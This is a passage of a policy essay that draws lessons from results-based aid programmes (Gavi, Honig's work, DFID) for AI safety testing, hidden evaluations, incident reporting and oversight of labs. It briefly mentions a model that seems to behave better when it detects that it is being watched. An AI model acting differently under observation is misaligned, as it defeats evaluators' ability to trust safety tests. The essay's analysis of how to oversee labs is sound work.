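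Five of the eight participants met their first targets. In El Salvador, according to a study that Dijkstra describes, preventive care for mothers and children grew by 42% in districts with results-based aid and 20% in those with ordinary aid, compared with districts that relied on national funds. The gains came from extra staff and facilities, and individual health workers were no more productive. So the bonus seems to have persuaded governments to spend more on poor districts, which is useful but is little evidence of what would make existing staff work better.

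Even a good outside survey can measure the wrong thing. Another study of the programme found that more clinics had antibiotics for newborns with sepsis, a dangerous infection, but a smaller share of the sick babies received the right antibiotics. Anyone who measured only the supplies would have reported a success.

For AI labs, the closest counterpart to a survey that checks official aid data is a safety test that the developer has never seen. Suppose a model scores 95% on a published safety test and 85% on a hidden one. The hidden test may simply be harder, so the gap alone doesn't show that the published test is flawed. But if the next model scores 99% on the published test and 80% on the hidden one, something is probably wrong with the published test. Similarly, in Gavi's case, the growth of the gap between official data and surveys was better evidence of distortion than the size of the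 gap.

Hidden tests don't stay hidden forever. Once a release depends on one, the company has a reason to work out what is in it, and each result gives it a clue. The testers could keep some tests to check the others and never use them in a decision. This would take a lot of work, because they would have to write difficult tests just for this purpose and replace any that leaked.

Records of real incidents are another possible source. The House bill would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and would let members of the public report one in confidence. The government would also have to send Congress and the president a yearly summary that doesn't name companies. A rise in reports would be hard to interpret, because it may mean that models are causing more harm, that more people are using them or that companies have become more honest. A regulator that punished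 whichever company reported most would soon receive fewer reports. A long list of minor incidents also may not help much in predicting a catastrophe.

### Weak incentives for weak measures

Clist and Dercon argue that the better a measure is, the more strongly a donor should reward it. This follows from the multitask model. The Girls' Education Challenge showed that putting about 10% of the money at risk could be enough to change what charities focused on. Donors don't always follow the advice, and in one education programme in Nepal, which had 84 indicators, only 0.1% of the funding depended on what children learned. Nearly all of it was tied to activities and outputs that might or might not help them learn.

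Incentives are harder to keep modest at a lab, because the regulator doesn't control how much money depends on a test result. If a new model would earn $100 million a week, a bad result that delays it by a month costs the lab about $400 million. The regulator can still make sure that no single score decides whether a model is released. A bad result on a weak test could lead to a closer investigation, but a good result would never be enough to clear a model.

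Requiring a company to investigate every failed test would produce many false alarms. If a safe model has a 10% chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 41% chance of failing at least one. The company would soon want fewer tests, and some of its complaints would be reasonable.

*Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* suggests using indicators mainly to start discussions about how to design a system, rather than to certify that the system is ethical. That seems sensible inside a company whose staff want those discussions, but a regulator eventually has to decide whether to act.

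Clist and Dercon offer a simpler alternative, which is that a donor who can observe the recipient's effort should pay for that effort instead of for results. Outsiders could check some safety work directly, for example whether independent testers had a model for six weeks or whether the company kept complete logs. This would bring back the counting of inputs that the results movement rightly complained about, and it would show only that the work took place. But where the available measure of danger is poor, requiring the work may be better than rewarding a misleading score.

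### Changing the indicators

Armenia changed its bonus indicators regularly, partly to prevent gaming. The Salud Mesoamérica Initiative also changed its indicators and let governments help choose them. Both schemes did well, but they had other advantages, so we can't tell how much the changes contributed.

Labs have a stronger reason to do this, since their tests become less useful over time anyway. Under the House bill, a verifier would have to explain how its methods would keep up with new models, and would lose its licence if technology made those methods obsolete. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them are no longer true.

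The main drawback of changing tests is that nobody can compare results over time, as happened with the English tests in Rwanda. Testers can avoid much of this problem by running both the old and new tests for one round. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old test and 60% on the new one, and its successor scores 70% on the new one. A reader who saw only 90% followed by 70% would think the models were getting worse, but the overlap shows an improvement.

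Frequent changes can also leave people confused. Researchers who studied the first 18 months of a Zambian health scheme found that most district officers and clinic staff didn't know what the indicators were, so the bonuses were unlikely to affect their work. A more serious objection is that a company with the power to replace obsolete tests can also use it to drop tests whose results it dislikes. Companies should therefore not make the final decision about when a test has become obsolete, even if they are usually the first to notice.

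### Money without bonuses

In the World Bank's trials, clinics given unconditional money often did about as well as clinics given bonuses. Dijkstra concludes more broadly that people who already share the donor's aims mostly need resources, and that general funding leaves them free to adapt.

This lesson doesn't apply to an AI company as a whole. A rural nurse may skip a test because she has no kit, but a company with billions in revenue that skips one has chosen to spend the money or time on something else. The nurse is more like the company's safety team, or a non-profit that tests its models. Either could have a fixed budget for several years, including computing, that nobody could cut after an unwelcome finding.

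Some of the money would go to research that leads nowhere, and without targets, people might not notice for years. USAID's farm advisers are a warning of this. An occasional outside review, with no yearly score, would catch some of these failures. The harder problem is that a safety team's budget depends on the company keeping its promise to fund it.

Outside testers could be more secure. The House bill would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of a government register. A similar levy could pay for audits, with somebody other than the company choosing the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say it is urgent to find alternatives to having the audited company pay, but their proposal leaves the choice open.

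### Honig's case for trusting professionals

All these remedies try to improve the measures or limit their influence. Honig (2020), in *Actually Navigating by Judgment*, proposes keeping measures but relying on them much less for work that nobody can measure well. He would use numbers to manage a team delivering vaccines and judgement to manage a team rebuilding a fragile country's health system. He would keep the teams separate because people find it hard to switch between the two approaches.

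Staff in the second team would still have to account for their decisions, by explaining them to colleagues and supervisors who understand the work. Doctors do this when they discuss a difficult case. A patient's death doesn't prove that the doctor made a mistake, so colleagues ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the doctor knew.

Honig's best example is a USAID project in Liberia where American officials, contractors and local staff worked closely together. Someone on the team was asking suppliers for bribes. Local colleagues heard about it and confronted the person for ruining the project for everyone, and the behaviour reportedly stopped. A distant auditor would probably never have found out. But the story comes from the people involved, and a team that gets on well may also protect its members.

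DFID's experience was less encouraging. In 2014 it introduced "Smart Rules" that gave staff more freedom and made one official responsible for each programme. A later version of the rules used the word "must" 64 times for this official's duties, which ranged from updating financial forecasts to ensuring that furniture was counted. Many officials believed they would be blamed if they used their judgement and something went wrong. Based on informal conversations with a few dozen people, Honig thinks the rules increased the use of judgement modestly at best.

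AI companies could easily repeat this. The House bill would have auditors assess whether a developer has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out its safety framework. That is worth checking, but if the same person has to sign every form and answer for every failure, they may put most of their effort into keeping the file complete.

The IGC wants agencies to hire better before they give staff more freedom. It cites a Zambian experiment in which job adverts that stressed career prospects attracted health workers who were better qualified, cared just as much about their communities and did a better job. Employers may therefore not have to choose between ambition and public spirit. The IGC also doubts that agencies can collect figures only for later evaluation, because staff will start working towards any figure they know the evaluation will use.

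Honig accepts that trust has to be justified. He believes it is justified at every aid agency he has seen, because most of the people there share the agency's goals. This is a generous view of aid agencies, and it is probably harder to extend to AI labs, which have products to sell.

### Whose judgement could the public trust?

People at an AI company have very different reasons to be careful, and the outsiders who might check on them have their own problems.

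| Who judges | What they know | What could bias them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Most about how the model behaves | Pay, loyalty and fear for their jobs |
| Senior managers | The model, the costs and the competition | Revenue from the launch |
| The board | Mainly what managers choose to tell it | Duties to investors, reliance on managers |
| Outside reviewers | What the company lets them see | Need for continued access or contracts |
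| Regulators | What the law lets them demand | Politics, and a shortage of experts |

Safety researchers are the closest match to Honig's field staff. They notice things that tests don't record, such as a model that seems to behave better when there are signs that it is being watched. Donations to AVERI from employees of AI companies suggest that some of them want more outside scrutiny of their employers. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried", but we don't know how many there are or what jobs they do.

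But senior managers, not the researchers, usually decide whether to release a model, and they are under the most commercial pressure. Honig's argument therefore supports giving safety researchers more freedom within the company, but not giving the company more freedom from outsiders such as regulators. His main condition for trusting aid workers is a shared mission, which is much weaker between a company and the public.

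The researchers' judgement would have more influence if it reached people who could act on it. A board that hears only from managers can't do much to restrain them, so a company could let researchers write a dissenting opinion on any release and send it unedited to the board and the outside reviewers. Brundage and colleagues would similarly give the full audit report to boards, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary to the public.

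None of these groups is reliable enough to decide alone. Outside reviewers have less at stake in a launch but may miss what insiders know. Regulators can force a company to answer but may understand its models least. The groups can make up for some of one another's weaknesses, provided they don't all depend on the same managers for information.

Better tests wouldn't remove the need for judgement. Under the House bill, a model's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a test score can't determine whether they do. Someone has to weigh a likely gain against an unlikely disaster, and the public can reasonably ask them to write down their reasons before the release and later compare those reasons with what happened. Honig compares judgement to a muscle that grows stronger with exercise. People at AI labs could practise on small failures,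 which are common enough to learn from, but we may still not know whose judgement to trust about a catastrophe.
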